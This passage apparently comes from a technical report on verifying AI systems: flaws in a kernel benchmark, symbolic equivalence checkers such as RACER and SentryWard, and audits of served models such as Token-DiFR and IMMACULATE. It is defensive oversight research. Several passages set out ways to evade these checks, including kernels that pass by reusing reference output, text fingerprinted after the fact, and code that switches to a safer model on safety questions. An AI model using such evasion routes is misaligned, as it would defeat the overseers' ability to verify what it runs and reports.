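Other papers have found different flaws in KernelBench. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels by reinforcement learning, reports that the benchmark ran the reference first and then let the new kernel reuse its output memory. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer could pass because the reference's results filled in the rest. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the benchmark overstated the share of correct kernels by 31%, based on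 extra tests written by an AI model and checked by people. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) reports fake speedups of 50 to 120 times and notes that each exercise used only one input configuration. A later version, *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), tests kernels on hidden inputs from four distributions.

Some checks don't depend on the choice of tolerance. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) proposes rejecting any kernel that crashes, returns an ordinary number where the reference returns NaN, or gives different answers on repeated runs. The last rule could reject usable production kernels, because some correct ones add numbers in an order that varies between runs. The paper's more broadly useful idea is to test the checker itself, using nineteen kernels written to cheat and a set of known good ones.

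### Which choices still need a specialist

For a standard operation, a general engineer can use PyTorch in 64-bit arithmetic as the reference. A laboratory's private kernel may be harder to test, because it can combine several operations or use a low-precision format with its own scaling rules. No library function then defines the right answer, so someone has to write the reference. This person needs to understand the mathematics of the intended calculation and the number format, but not necessarily how to make a GPU run fast. Ideally, they haven't seen the kernel, so they won't copy its mistakes.

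If a trusted kernel already exists for the same operation and format, engineers can replace much of the judgment in setting a tolerance with measurement. A new format may have no such kernel, so a specialist may have to work out how large the rounding errors can get. When a kernel fails by a small margin, a general engineer can often narrow down the cause by running it in a more precise format. Rounding error should shrink, while an error such as InstanceNorm's extra 2ε stays the same size.

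A specialist adds most by choosing the test inputs. One person could write a list of awkward sizes, thresholds and special values for many engineers to reuse. But each kernel also changes method at its own points, such as the size at which it starts splitting a sum among several cores. Anthropic's compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, and a general list might have missed them. A specialist could read a kernel just to find these points, which should take far less time than judging every line. Choosing inputs this way wouldn't rule out timing errors, such as a missing wait, because no choice of inputs can force every possible order of events.

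## Proving that two kernels compute the same function

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input and every possible order of events. Several recent tools can produce such proofs automatically for many production kernels. Most use symbolic equivalence checking, which runs a kernel and its reference on algebraic variables instead of numbers, then checks whether the resulting formulas are always equal.

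### Running a program on symbols

Vu and Tan illustrate the idea with two tiny programs that take the inputs *x* and *y*. Program A adds the inputs and squares the total, while program B adds up three products:

A: (*x* + *y*)²

B: *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*²

A computer algebra system, which manipulates formulas exactly, expands A and subtracts B. The result is 0, so the programs agree for every *x* and *y*. If B contained *xy* where it should have 2*xy*, the subtraction would leave *xy*, and testing the programs with any two nonzero inputs would reveal the mistake.

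Because the formulas are exact, the check needs no tolerance. For example, the variance in the faulty InstanceNorm kernel differs from the correct one by 2ε. That difference could pass for rounding error in a test, but the algebraic check catches it because 2ε is not zero. The symbols also stand for rare input values and whatever was left in uninitialised memory, and the tool can identify every address the kernel writes to.

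### How RACER compares two kernels

Vu and Tan's tool, RACER, does this for compiled kernels. They demonstrate it on an old bug in vLLM's code for rotary embeddings, which encode a word's position by rotating pairs of numbers. GPT-J models pair neighbours, so with four numbers the first goes with the second and the third with the fourth. GPT-NeoX models pair the first with the third and the second with the fourth. vLLM was using the NeoX kernel for GPT-J models. RACER's check has four steps:

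1. An engineer writes a short Python description of the comparison. It names the kernel and the reference, and gives the tensor sizes and the number of threads.
2. RACER compiles both programs to PTX, so they can be in different languages.
3. RACER works through the PTX instructions and builds up a formula for each number in the output.
4. It subtracts the reference's formula from the kernel's, one output number at a time.

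Call the four inputs *x*₀ to *x*₃, and let *c*₀ and *s*₀ be the cosine and sine for the first rotation. The first output number is then:

Kernel: *c*₀*x*₀ − *s*₀*x*₂

Reference: *c*₀*x*₀ − *s*₀*x*₁

Difference: *s*₀(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

If *s*₀ and *x*₁ are 1 and *x*₂ is 0, the difference is 1, so RACER returns "inequivalent", along with the values for which the two programs differ. It returns "equivalent" only if it has proved that the programs agree on every output number. It returns "unknown" if it has found no disagreement but cannot prove that every output number matches.

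RACER runs a kernel's threads one at a time, switching to the next when the current thread reaches a barrier or another point where threads must meet. Once all the required threads have arrived, they continue. This order could hide a missing barrier, because the thread that writes a value might run before the one that reads it. RACER therefore records every read and write between barriers and reports any conflicting pair whose order the program doesn't enforce. It also treats the data from an asynchronous copy as unavailable until the kernel has waited for the copy to finish.

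The basic method is far too slow. A simple version timed out after ten minutes on a softmax of four rows of 64 numbers. RACER saves time with shape reduction, which relies on many output numbers having the same formula with different inputs. In a matrix multiplication, for example, the number in row 5, column 7 of the result comes from row 5 of the first matrix and column 7 of the second. After proving one output number correct, RACER looks for a way to rename the inputs that turns that number's two formulas into the two formulas for another number. If both match exactly, it can reuse the proof.

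For one linear-attention kernel, 16 proofs covered 8,192 output numbers. The check took 71 seconds, while an attempt to prove every number separately was still unfinished after more than ten minutes. Shape reduction doesn't extend a proof to tensors of other sizes, despite its name.

The algebra system often can't determine whether a complicated difference is zero. RACER then puts the same numbers into both formulas and calculates the difference exactly, or within guaranteed bounds for functions such as square roots. A nonzero result proves that the kernels differ, but a zero doesn't show that they agree on other inputs. If the test finds no difference, RACER uses Z3, a general-purpose theorem prover, to search for an input for which the formulas give different results. This helps with kernels such as Hardshrink, which was wrong only at its threshold.

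### What RACER found

Vu and Tan report these results for their 2,408 public kernels:

| Result | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent in at least one configuration, with no sign of a bug in any | 1,698 | 70.5% |
| Possible bug | 197 | 8.2% |
| Out of time in every attempt that could have decided | 14 | 0.6% |
| RACER couldn't execute the kernel | 499 | 20.7% |

Only 23 kernels, about 1% of the total, had unknown verdicts, and the table counts them as possible bugs. The 499 kernels that RACER couldn't execute are a bigger problem. Some choose a memory address or a branch based on the data, and others use integer operations or synchronisation that RACER doesn't support. A reviewer learns nothing about whether these kernels are correct, and they may be more complicated than average.

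Of the 82 distinct bugs, 76 were new, and 41 of those had some confirmation by the time of the paper. Developers had fixed 29 and acknowledged four, and independent contributors had backed the other eight. The confirmation rate varies a lot between projects. All 11 new bugs in flash-linear-attention have confirmation, but only 5 of the 23 in FlagGems do. The unconfirmed reports could be mistaken, or nobody may have looked at them yet.

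Vu and Tan also estimated how many of the 82 bugs other methods would find. An ideal differential tester, with an independent reference and enough time to try every possible input, could find 47, though this figure is a judgment about each bug, not a measurement. In actual runs, NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer found 18 and an earlier equivalence checker, Volta, found 9. The comparison favours RACER because all the bugs come from a study built around RACER, which would leave out any bug that Volta could find and RACER misses. Even so, these bugs were in published libraries, most of which had tests, so RACER finds faults that ordinary practice misses.

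The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Dividing 82 by 197 wouldn't produce one, because a single bug can affect several kernels and the paper omits duplicates and new findings that hadn't been reported to developers.

The paper also doesn't report how many hours people spent, so a review team could use it to estimate computing time but not staff time. RACER exposed 76 of the 82 bugs automatically, and people found the other six by reading kernels beside the formulas that RACER couldn't resolve. People also reviewed the other possible bugs, and AI agents drafted some of the references and helped investigate.

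### Proving that timing can't change the result

The fastest kernels on recent chips rely on signals that are more complicated than ordinary barriers. A signal keeps one counter for threads that have yet to arrive and another for data that has yet to arrive. The data counter goes up when a warp announces a copy and down when the copy finishes, and the signal fires when both counters reach zero. Wu and colleagues designed SentryWard for kernels of this kind. It checks three things, in this order:

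- each signal fires after the same set of events, whatever the timing;
- the program puts all conflicting memory accesses in order, and doesn't free memory that is still in use;
- the kernel computes the same function as its reference.

A kernel has far too many possible timings to try each one, so SentryWard simulates one complete run and records which events made each signal fire. It then builds a graph of which events must come before which others, and checks whether any order the graph allows could make a signal fire early or late. Wu and colleagues prove that, under their model of the chip, a kernel passes this check if and only if its signals behave the same way in every possible run.

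Take the faulty matrix multiplication in which a warp announces its two copies separately. Each copy moves 8,192 numbers.

| Event | Threads yet to arrive | Numbers yet to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| The warp arrives and announces the first copy | 0 | 8,192 |
| The first copy finishes | 0 | 0 |

Both counters are now zero, so the signal fires too early. The graph allows this order, so SentryWard rejects the kernel. The correct version passes because it announces both copies at once.

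SentryWard also uses this graph to find races. For each pair of conflicting memory accesses, it searches for a path from one to the other and reports a race if there is none. In the kernel with the missing wait, it reports a race because no path leads from the tensor cores' write to the threads' read.

Once a kernel passes these checks, each read returns the same value in every run with the same inputs. SentryWard can therefore write each output as a formula and compare it with the reference, usually an ordinary PyTorch program. If the kernel adds up 64 terms at a time and the reference adds them one by one, SentryWard checks that the terms have the same form and that the kernel includes each of them exactly once, so it doesn't have to expand a long sum.

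Wu and colleagues tried SentryWard on 189 configurations of kernels from 12 libraries and compilers, all for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs:

| Result | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Verified | 105 |
| Flagged for a possible fault | 64 |
| Unsupported, because the kernel's path depends on run-time data | 17 |
| Not proved equivalent to the reference | 2 |
| Out of time or memory | 1 |

The median successful proof took 14.9 seconds. Wu and colleagues inspected the two kernels that SentryWard couldn't prove equivalent to their references and found that both gave different results from the references on some permitted inputs.

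Of the 64 flags, 33 concern the lifetime of a resource, such as memory that a kernel might free before a read has finished. Another 18 are possible races, 8 are signals that could fire at the wrong time, and 5 are uses of instructions whose result NVIDIA doesn't define. There are fewer than 64 separate bugs because one fault affects ten variants of the forward kernel in FlashAttention, a widely used attention library.

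The paper lists 15 findings in more detail. Developers have confirmed at least ten of them and fixed at least seven, in CUTLASS, FlashMLA, FlashInfer and vLLM. Three others match faults that the developers of PyTorch and TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving library, fixed independently. Wu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the full set. A justified flag doesn't always mean that a kernel gives wrong answers. For example, the compiler was already adding the wait that was missing from the CUTLASS kernel.

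The fault in FlashMLA, a library of attention kernels, shows what proving equivalence adds to testing. The threads exchange values through a shared buffer, and after the last exchange they reuse the buffer without waiting for their partners to finish reading. The kernel passed all 1,534 of its tests on a Blackwell GPU. Wu and colleagues then added a short delay before the final read, and 637 of the tests gave wrong outputs. With one extra barrier, all 1,534 passed despite the delay.

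### What the other tools prove

Driscoll and colleagues built Volta, which they describe as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. One of their examples is softmax. FlashAttention uses a version that subtracts the largest input, *M*, from every exponent so that the numbers stay small. With two inputs, the first output is:

*e*^(*x*₁) / (*e*^(*x*₁) + *e*^(*x*₂)) = *e*^(*x*₁ − *M*) / (*e*^(*x*₁ − *M*) + *e*^(*x*₂ − *M*))

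The two sides are equal because multiplying the top and bottom of the right-hand side by *e*^*M* gives the left-hand side. The real kernel is harder to check because it updates *M* as it reads along the row, so its formulas contain many nested corrections. Volta proved three FlashAttention kernels equivalent to a simple attention kernel in under three minutes each. When checking a single output number from the same kernels, Z3 stopped without a proof after more than five minutes, even with a rule for multiplying exponentials.

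Volta has also verified AI-written kernels, including three matrix multiplications by Claude Code and a convolution that ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version. While checking the convolution, Driscoll and colleagues found that 64 threads can read from a 48-number array in shared memory without crashing on the three GPU generations they tried. Compute Sanitizer can also miss the out-of-bounds reads, but Volta tracks the array's size and reports them.

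Volta compares only the first thread block of each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way. It doesn't support square roots or the asynchronous copies that SentryWard was built for. In Vu and Tan's comparison, unsupported instructions stopped Volta in 41 cases, which explains much of its low score.

GPUVerify proves narrower properties. According to *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, it checks kernels written in the older, synchronous style for races and for barrier divergence, which occurs when only some threads reach a barrier. It needs no reference to compare against, but a kernel that passes may still compute the wrong function.

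ProofWright works from CUDA code and uses AI models to write the proofs. Separate proof-checking programs accept or reject them, so a mistake by the AI model should normally make a proof fail rather than let a false one through. But Vu and Tan note that people had to validate by hand the translation between the two proof systems that ProofWright combines. ProofWright can prove which function a kernel computes only for some elementwise kernels, in which each output number depends on the inputs at the same position. Biberstein and colleagues report that ProofWright has so far handled only some of the kernels in the first level of KernelBench.

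A company that trains a large model splits the work among many GPUs, and a mistake in the split can change the result even if every kernel is correct. TrainVerify checks that the plan for splitting the work is mathematically equivalent to a specification of the model, as *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) explains. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) reports that this can take days for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. That paper's tool, Scalify, checked large models in minutes on an ordinary six-core processor, though its experiments covered running models, not training them.

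| Tool | What it examines | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | The plan for training on many devices | The plan matches the model's specification |
| ProofWright | CUDA code | Memory and thread safety and, for some elementwise kernels, agreement with PyTorch |
| GPUVerify | CUDA or OpenCL kernels | No races and no barrier divergence |
| Volta | PTX for one thread block | The same function as the reference, with no races or deadlocks |
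| RACER | PTX for all thread blocks, including several launches in a row | The same function as the reference at the chosen sizes |
| SentryWard | PTX with asynchronous copies and signals | The same function as the reference, whatever the timing |

A reviewer could use TrainVerify on the plan and RACER or SentryWard on the kernels, since a proof about one doesn't cover the other. None of these tools would help verify the claim that graders never saw the chain of thought.

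### What a proof leaves open

RACER, SentryWard and Volta all treat numbers as exact. Driscoll and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that a checker that modelled rounding would probably reject many heavily optimised kernels because they add numbers in a different order from their references. But the tools therefore can't detect numerical failures. In the 32-bit format, *e*⁸⁹ is already too large to store. Given an input of 100, the simple softmax kernel divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, while the FlashAttention version works. Volta proves the two equivalent because they would match if numbers were exact, but their outputs differ on the chip.

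Volta also treats a conversion between number formats as changing nothing. It could therefore pass a kernel that rounds a running total to 16 bits when it should keep 32. Claude dropped likely tokens because of a similar fault involving mixed precision, although that fault occurred on a TPU.

A reviewer therefore still needs numerical tests. The proof makes them easier to interpret, because a remaining difference is much more likely to come from rounding than from a mistake in the formula. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes a stricter check of whether two compiled kernels produce identical bits. The check records each kernel's arithmetic as a tree, reduces the tree to a short signature and compares the signatures. A fast kernel would usually fail this check against a simple reference, so the check seems more useful for showing that a recompiled version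 of an approved kernel still rounds the same way.

Proofs from RACER and SentryWard also hold only for particular tensor sizes and launch settings. Running a separate proof for each configuration partly solves this problem. If a server uses 256 batch sizes and each proof takes SentryWard's median of 14.9 seconds, checking them all takes about 64 minutes. Checking 10,000 configurations would take about 41 hours. These estimates are optimistic because longer calculations take more time, and 146 of RACER's kernels timed out in at least one configuration. The reviewer also needs a complete list of the configurations in use, which only the company can provide. For memory errors alone, Vu and Tan mention a tool, M2K, that leaves the tensor sizes as symbols and so can cover many at once.

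The proofs stop at PTX, so they can't detect errors that NVIDIA's compiler introduces when it translates PTX into machine code, or changes that engineers make directly to the machine code, as DeepSeek's engineers did. A differential test runs the real machine code and can catch some of these errors, which is another reason to use both methods.

The reference can be wrong too. For some comparisons, Vu and Tan used another configuration of the same kernel as the reference, so the comparison would miss a mistake common to both. In the vLLM example, each kernel was correct for one family of models, but vLLM had used one of them for the wrong family. Before RACER can give a useful result, someone has to know which pairing the model requires, which takes knowledge of the model but not of GPUs.

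Finally, the tools are part of the trusted base, which is everything a check relies on without verifying. Wu and colleagues based SentryWard's model of the chip on their own interpretation of NVIDIA's documentation. The model assumes that a write becomes visible to all threads immediately, so SentryWard doesn't check fences. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* mentions another tool, Dartagnan, that includes PTX's rules on when writes become visible. Driscoll and colleagues used a proof assistant to verify the main lemma behind Volta, but the Volta program could still have a bug.

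Some proofs also depend on assumptions that the user supplies. Serving engines often look up memory locations in a table whose contents SentryWard can't determine in advance. The user can specify, for example, that all the entries are different. If the table ever contains duplicates, the proof no longer applies. Wu and colleagues cite a recent project, TxVerify, that makes each kernel's assumptions explicit. A reviewer could check those assumptions against the rest of the serving code.

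Planted faults can test a tool, just as they can test a human reviewer. Running both RACER and SentryWard on the same kernel would also help, though both could still model PTX incorrectly in the same way.

### How much a non-specialist can do

A general engineer could run these tools on many standard kernels without reading the kernels. If a tool returns "equivalent", the engineer can record the result with the configurations and assumptions it covers. If RACER returns "inequivalent", it provides an input on which the two programs' outputs should differ, and the engineer can run both programs on that input to check.

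Writing the reference is harder. SentryWard can use a PyTorch program as the reference, which many engineers can write. RACER and Volta compare two GPU programs, so someone has to write a simple reference kernel if none exists. The kernel doesn't have to be fast, and an AI model can draft it, as some models did for Vu and Tan. The engineer could then test the draft against PyTorch before using it in a proof.

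A specialist usually has to review flags for races and memory lifetimes. The tool identifies the two events that could happen in the wrong order, but someone has to work out whether the compiler or another part of the program prevents this. Adding a delay, as Wu and colleagues did for FlashMLA, can make a race visible to an engineer who can't follow the whole argument. The fault is real if the delay makes the outputs wrong, but if they stay right, the engineer still needs a specialist's opinion.

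The tools could greatly reduce how much code specialists have to read. RACER left 29% of its kernels unsettled or flagged, and SentryWard left 44% of its configurations in the same state. Suppose that all 200,000 lines in the earlier staffing example were kernels and that specialists read only those shares, with two people reading each line.

| | No tool | At RACER's rate | At SentryWard's rate |
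|---|---|---|---|
| Lines for specialists to read | 200,000 | 59,000 | 89,000 |
| First reading by five reviewers | 27 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Hours a week to keep up with changes | 133 | 39 | 59 |

Five reviewers together have 100 hours a week. With either tool they could keep up with the changes, which they couldn't do by reading alone. The real saving would be smaller, because they would also have to set tolerances, check assumptions and investigate whatever the tools flag. A laboratory's private kernels may also be harder for the tools to check than the public ones in these experiments.

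The kernels that Volta can't handle may also be among the more important ones. Driscoll and colleagues give the example of top-k kernels, which pick out the largest numbers in a list. Volta can't handle these because the numbers they swap depend on the data. Top-k was also the operation that Anthropic's compiler got wrong.

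## Checking a running system without reading all its code

Proofs and kernel tests check one kernel at a time, but a reviewer can also check a whole running system by its answers. The reviewer collects answers from the company's servers, works out what a trusted copy of the model would have answered, and compares the two. This single check can reveal a fault in a kernel, the compiler, the chip or the routing rules, as long as the fault changes the answers.

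Servers that supposedly run the same model can differ a lot. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of outside companies that serve Kimi K2, an open model. On rough measures of how the model used tools, some of their versions were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version. Faults are hard to distinguish from the variation that correct servers also produce.

### Why the same request can get different answers

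Answers vary partly because the serving engine picks each token at random, favouring those with high scores, or logits. A reviewer can remove this deliberate randomness by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random numbers. They can also set the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, to zero, so the engine always picks the highest-scoring token.

Even then the answers can differ. Thinking Machines sent the same request to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The order of floating-point additions changes with the batch, which slightly changes the logits. This changes which token the engine picks only when two tokens have nearly equal scores, but a single different token can change the rest of the answer because the model continues from it.

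Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, can vary for another reason. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that some of these models choose the sub-networks partly based on what else is in the batch. Another user's request can therefore affect which sub-networks handle a token.

A reviewer can deal with this variation by making every run identical, or by measuring how much correct servers vary and looking for larger variation.

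### Making every run identical

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service built to give the same output, bit for bit, whenever someone repeats a request. Each request specifies the model, the software package, the type of GPU, the driver version and the seed. The service's own kernels always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch. The operator signs a receipt containing a hash of the output, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the output changes. Anyone with the same setup can then repeat the request and compare hashes.

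In the company's own tests, two machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs processed 1,000 prompts in 10,000 runs, and every hash matched. The custom kernels ran at 95% to 98% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library. The engineers also traced some early mismatches to faulty memory, so an exact comparison can reveal broken hardware as well as wrong software. They now require operators to turn on error correction.

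The method works only if the verifier has the same type of chip. When the company compared an H100 with the older A100, none of the outputs matched, although the logits differed by only about one part in ten million. A company that serves a model on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, would need a separate set of verifying machines for each.

A company might not need special kernels if it kept detailed enough records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) points out that many fast serving engines already produce bit-for-bit identical outputs when the hardware, kernels and batch size stay the same. The company would have to log the contents of each batch, the kernel versions, the seeds and how it split the model among GPUs. The verifier could then rerun the whole batch on identical hardware. However, checking even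 one request would require seeing every request in the batch, which is a privacy problem if the requests come from real customers.

Cankaya and colleagues also report that DeepSeek has published kernels whose results don't depend on the batch, with supposedly little loss of speed in a large production model. Baker and colleagues suggest another option, converting the model's numbers to integers. Integer addition is exact, so its order doesn't matter, provided the program always handles totals too large to store in the same way. But the conversion changes the model slightly, so a company would have to run its safety tests on the converted version.

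### How Token-DiFR compares tokens

Karvonen and colleagues accept that correct servers vary, and measure whether a server's differences from a reference are larger than normal. Their main method, Token-DiFR, works with the serving engine vLLM without any changes to it:

1. The company and the verifier agree on a seed.
2. The server answers a request as usual, and the verifier receives the request and the answer.
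3. The verifier feeds both into a trusted reference implementation, which calculates the logits at every position in the answer.
4. At each position, the verifier uses the seed to generate the same random numbers as the server, multiplies them by the temperature and adds them to the logits. The token with the highest total is the one the reference would have picked.
5. The verifier subtracts the total for the server's token from the total for the reference's token. The result is 0 if the tokens are the same.
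6. The verifier averages these scores over many tokens and compares the average with those of servers that are known to be correct.

In the third step, the reference processes the server's answer instead of generating its own, so one different token doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison. The reference can also process all the positions at once, typically handling three to five times as many tokens per second as when generating an answer.

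Here is an invented example with three possible tokens and a temperature of 1:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total | Score if the server picked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| dog | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| fox | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The reference picks "dog". A rounding error of 0.01 couldn't make a correct server pick "cat", because the totals are 0.3 apart. If the totals were only 0.001 apart, the same error could change the pick, but the score would be only 0.001. Rounding therefore tends to produce rare and small scores, while a different model or a faulty sampler produces larger or more frequent ones.

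The shared seed leaves the server very little choice of tokens. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Without a seed, a verifier can measure the average probability that the reference assigns to the server's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this simpler check by running a degraded model and adjusting its temperature until the average looked right, but Token-DiFR still detected the model.

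### What Token-DiFR detected

The experiments used three open models and about a million output tokens for each of nine setups per model. Five setups were correct and differed only in the GPU, in how the engineers split the model among GPUs, or in the serving software. The other four each had one deliberate fault:

- 4-bit quantisation, which stores the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16;
- an 8-bit cache for the intermediate results that the model reuses from earlier tokens;
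- a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0;
- the wrong seed.

Karvonen and colleagues report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of faulty batches a detector catches against the share of correct batches it wrongly flags. A batch is a group of tokens whose scores the verifier averages. AUC is the probability that a random faulty batch gets a higher score than a random correct one, so a detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The paper uses a stricter version that counts only the part of the curve where the detector wrongly flags at most 1% of correct batches.

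In the best-known result, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, which is a couple of hundred words. The other faults and the largest model were harder:

| Fault | Tokens needed for the two smaller models | Largest model, on mixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantisation | 100–500 | Detected with a few thousand tokens |
| Wrong seed | 100–500 | Detected with a few thousand tokens |
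| 8-bit cache | 1,000–5,000 | Detected |
| Temperature of 1.1 | At most a few thousand | Not reliably detected |

The largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, and its results vary more between correct setups. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the server, Token-DiFR detected even the small temperature change from a few thousand tokens. Giving more weight to rare, large scores also helped.

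The researchers also simulated a bug in which the sampler ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random from either the top 2 or the top 32. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B, but its standard score missed the top-2 version on the largest model with mixed hardware.

This is encouraging for faults like Anthropic's compiler bug, which sometimes made Claude drop the most likely token. The reference would usually have picked the missing token, so each drop would probably have produced a noticeable score. Answers from normal use also include those produced at the batch sizes that triggered the bug. But the reference would have to run without the same fault. If the verifier had used the same compiler and batch sizes, the reference might have dropped the token too. EigenAI's design has this weakness because its verifiers run the operator's own software package.

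Choosing which setups count as correct takes some judgment. One of the five used Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, and on the largest model its differences from the reference were about as big as those from the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison for that model because including it would have made real faults harder to detect. They say users have to decide whether such differences are acceptable. For a safety claim, the relevant setups are the ones the company used in its safety tests.

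A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares the numbers inside the model instead of its tokens. The server compresses these numbers into a short fingerprint and sends it with the answer. The fingerprint reveals small differences even when the tokens match. The method detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from only two tokens. However, it can't show that the model wrote the answer. A dishonest company could write any text, run the correct model over it, and send a valid fingerprint. Token-DiFR would catch this, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

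Either method needs the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can check a company that serves an open model, but a reviewer of Claude or GPT would have to work inside the company or use equipment that both sides trust. For an open model, a user can do a rough check at temperature zero without arranging a seed, but a dishonest company could pass it by running the proper model only for those requests. The experiments didn't cover speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

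### Auditing a model that stays secret

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check that a company's servers run the model it claims, without giving the auditor the weights. The company first publishes a hash of the model so that it can't later substitute a different one. For each answer, the server records the logits used to choose each token and returns a hash of that record. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving the answers, the auditor identifies itself and asks the company to prove that they came from the claimed model.

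To produce the proof, the company runs the same request through a high-precision version of the model and forces it to make the same choices as the server. The company then measures the distance between the two versions' probabilities at each step, for example by taking half the sum of the absolute differences. If the server gave two tokens probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the precise model gave them 65% and 35%, the distance is (0.05 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.05. Guo and colleagues call the pattern of these distances over many steps the logit distance distribution.

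Correct servers almost never produce a large distance. The table gives the share of distances above 0.1 for two models:

| What the server ran | Llama 3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| The claimed model in 16-bit format | 0.017% | 0.17% |
| The claimed model in 8-bit format | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| A smaller model from the same family | 11% | 28% |

The auditor flags a request if too many of its distances are large. Guo and colleagues set the threshold very high to avoid false accusations, so the auditor catches only 1.3% to 10.3% of requests that a server handled in 8-bit format, depending on the model and the questions. It catches 42% to 99% of requests that went to a smaller model.

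A low detection rate is enough to catch the company if it cheats often. Suppose it cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor detects 1% of those. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of catching it, and 3,000 audits have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. This assumes the company can't recognise the auditor's requests.

The false-alarm rate is less certain. Guo and colleagues put it below one in 100,000 requests, but they tested only thousands. None of the correct requests triggered a flag, so they estimated the rate by fitting a statistical model to the most extreme results.

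Recording the logits slowed the servers by 1% or less, but each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. At the lower figure, a proof for a ten-second answer takes about 67 minutes, and 3,000 such proofs take about 139 days of machine time. The company can spread this work over many machines, and the total is still small compared with the machine time needed to serve billions of requests.

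The paper says the framework needs no trusted hardware, but the prototype produces its proofs inside a secure enclave on an Intel processor. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to alter. A purely mathematical proof would not rely on Intel but is far slower. Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that proving a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

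IMMACULATE is also designed to catch companies that cheat to save money, which is profitable only if they cheat often, but a safety fault can matter even if it is rare. If a fault affected 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, and auditing a faulty request had a 1% chance of detecting the fault, an auditor would need to audit about 37,000 requests for a 95% chance of detecting it.

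### Repeating samples of training and use

Similar methods can check how a company trained a model. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme for international agreements in which a country or company declares the code, data and intermediate results of a training run. Developers normally save checkpoints of the model during training. The verifier picks a random pair of neighbouring checkpoints, resumes training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and checks that the result is close to the later one. To check how the model is used, the verifier repeats a random sample of requests.

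Cankaya and colleagues also require the company to hand over hashes of its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise the company could alter only those records.

As with the grading errors, if a fraction *f* of the records is false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 checks. These chances are nearly the same for a billion requests as for a million. The formula assumes that a check always recognises a false record. If it recognises only a fraction *d* of them, *f* becomes *f* × *d*, as in the IMMACULATE example.

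Sampling works less well for training, where one altered segment might be enough to do harm. If checkpoints divide a training run into 10,000 segments and one is altered, checking 300 segments has only a 3% chance of including it and uses about 3% of the original run's computing power.

A dishonest developer might also invent records that pass the check. Baker and colleagues give the example of supposed training code that only copies in finished weights hidden in the "data". Code for serving a model might switch to a safer model whenever a question is about safety. In both cases, repeating the declared computation gives the declared result, because re-execution confirms only that the declared code ran, not that it does what the developer claims.

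The verifier can make such tricks harder by limiting the form the code may take. In ordinary training, each step calculates gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring every update to have this form:

new weights = old weights + a simple function of the gradients

Verifiers can replace the developer's gradient code with a version they already trust and check that the results agree. Most of what the developer can still vary is in the code that runs the model and measures its error, so reviewers can concentrate on that code.

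Another safeguard is to present the training data in a random order that the developer can't choose. This rules out attacks that depend on a carefully arranged sequence, but it doesn't suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains. Claims about graders concern this kind of training. Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments.

A narrower form of re-execution could help check the claim that no grader saw the chain of thought. If the grader is a language model and the company has logged its inputs and seeds, a reviewer could take a random sample of these inputs and use Token-DiFR to check whether they lead to the scores and comments the grader wrote. If the log leaves out reasoning that the grader received, the reference run will use different text, and many of its tokens should not match the grader's. This would test the logging code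 without anyone reading it, though nobody seems to have tried it on a real training run.

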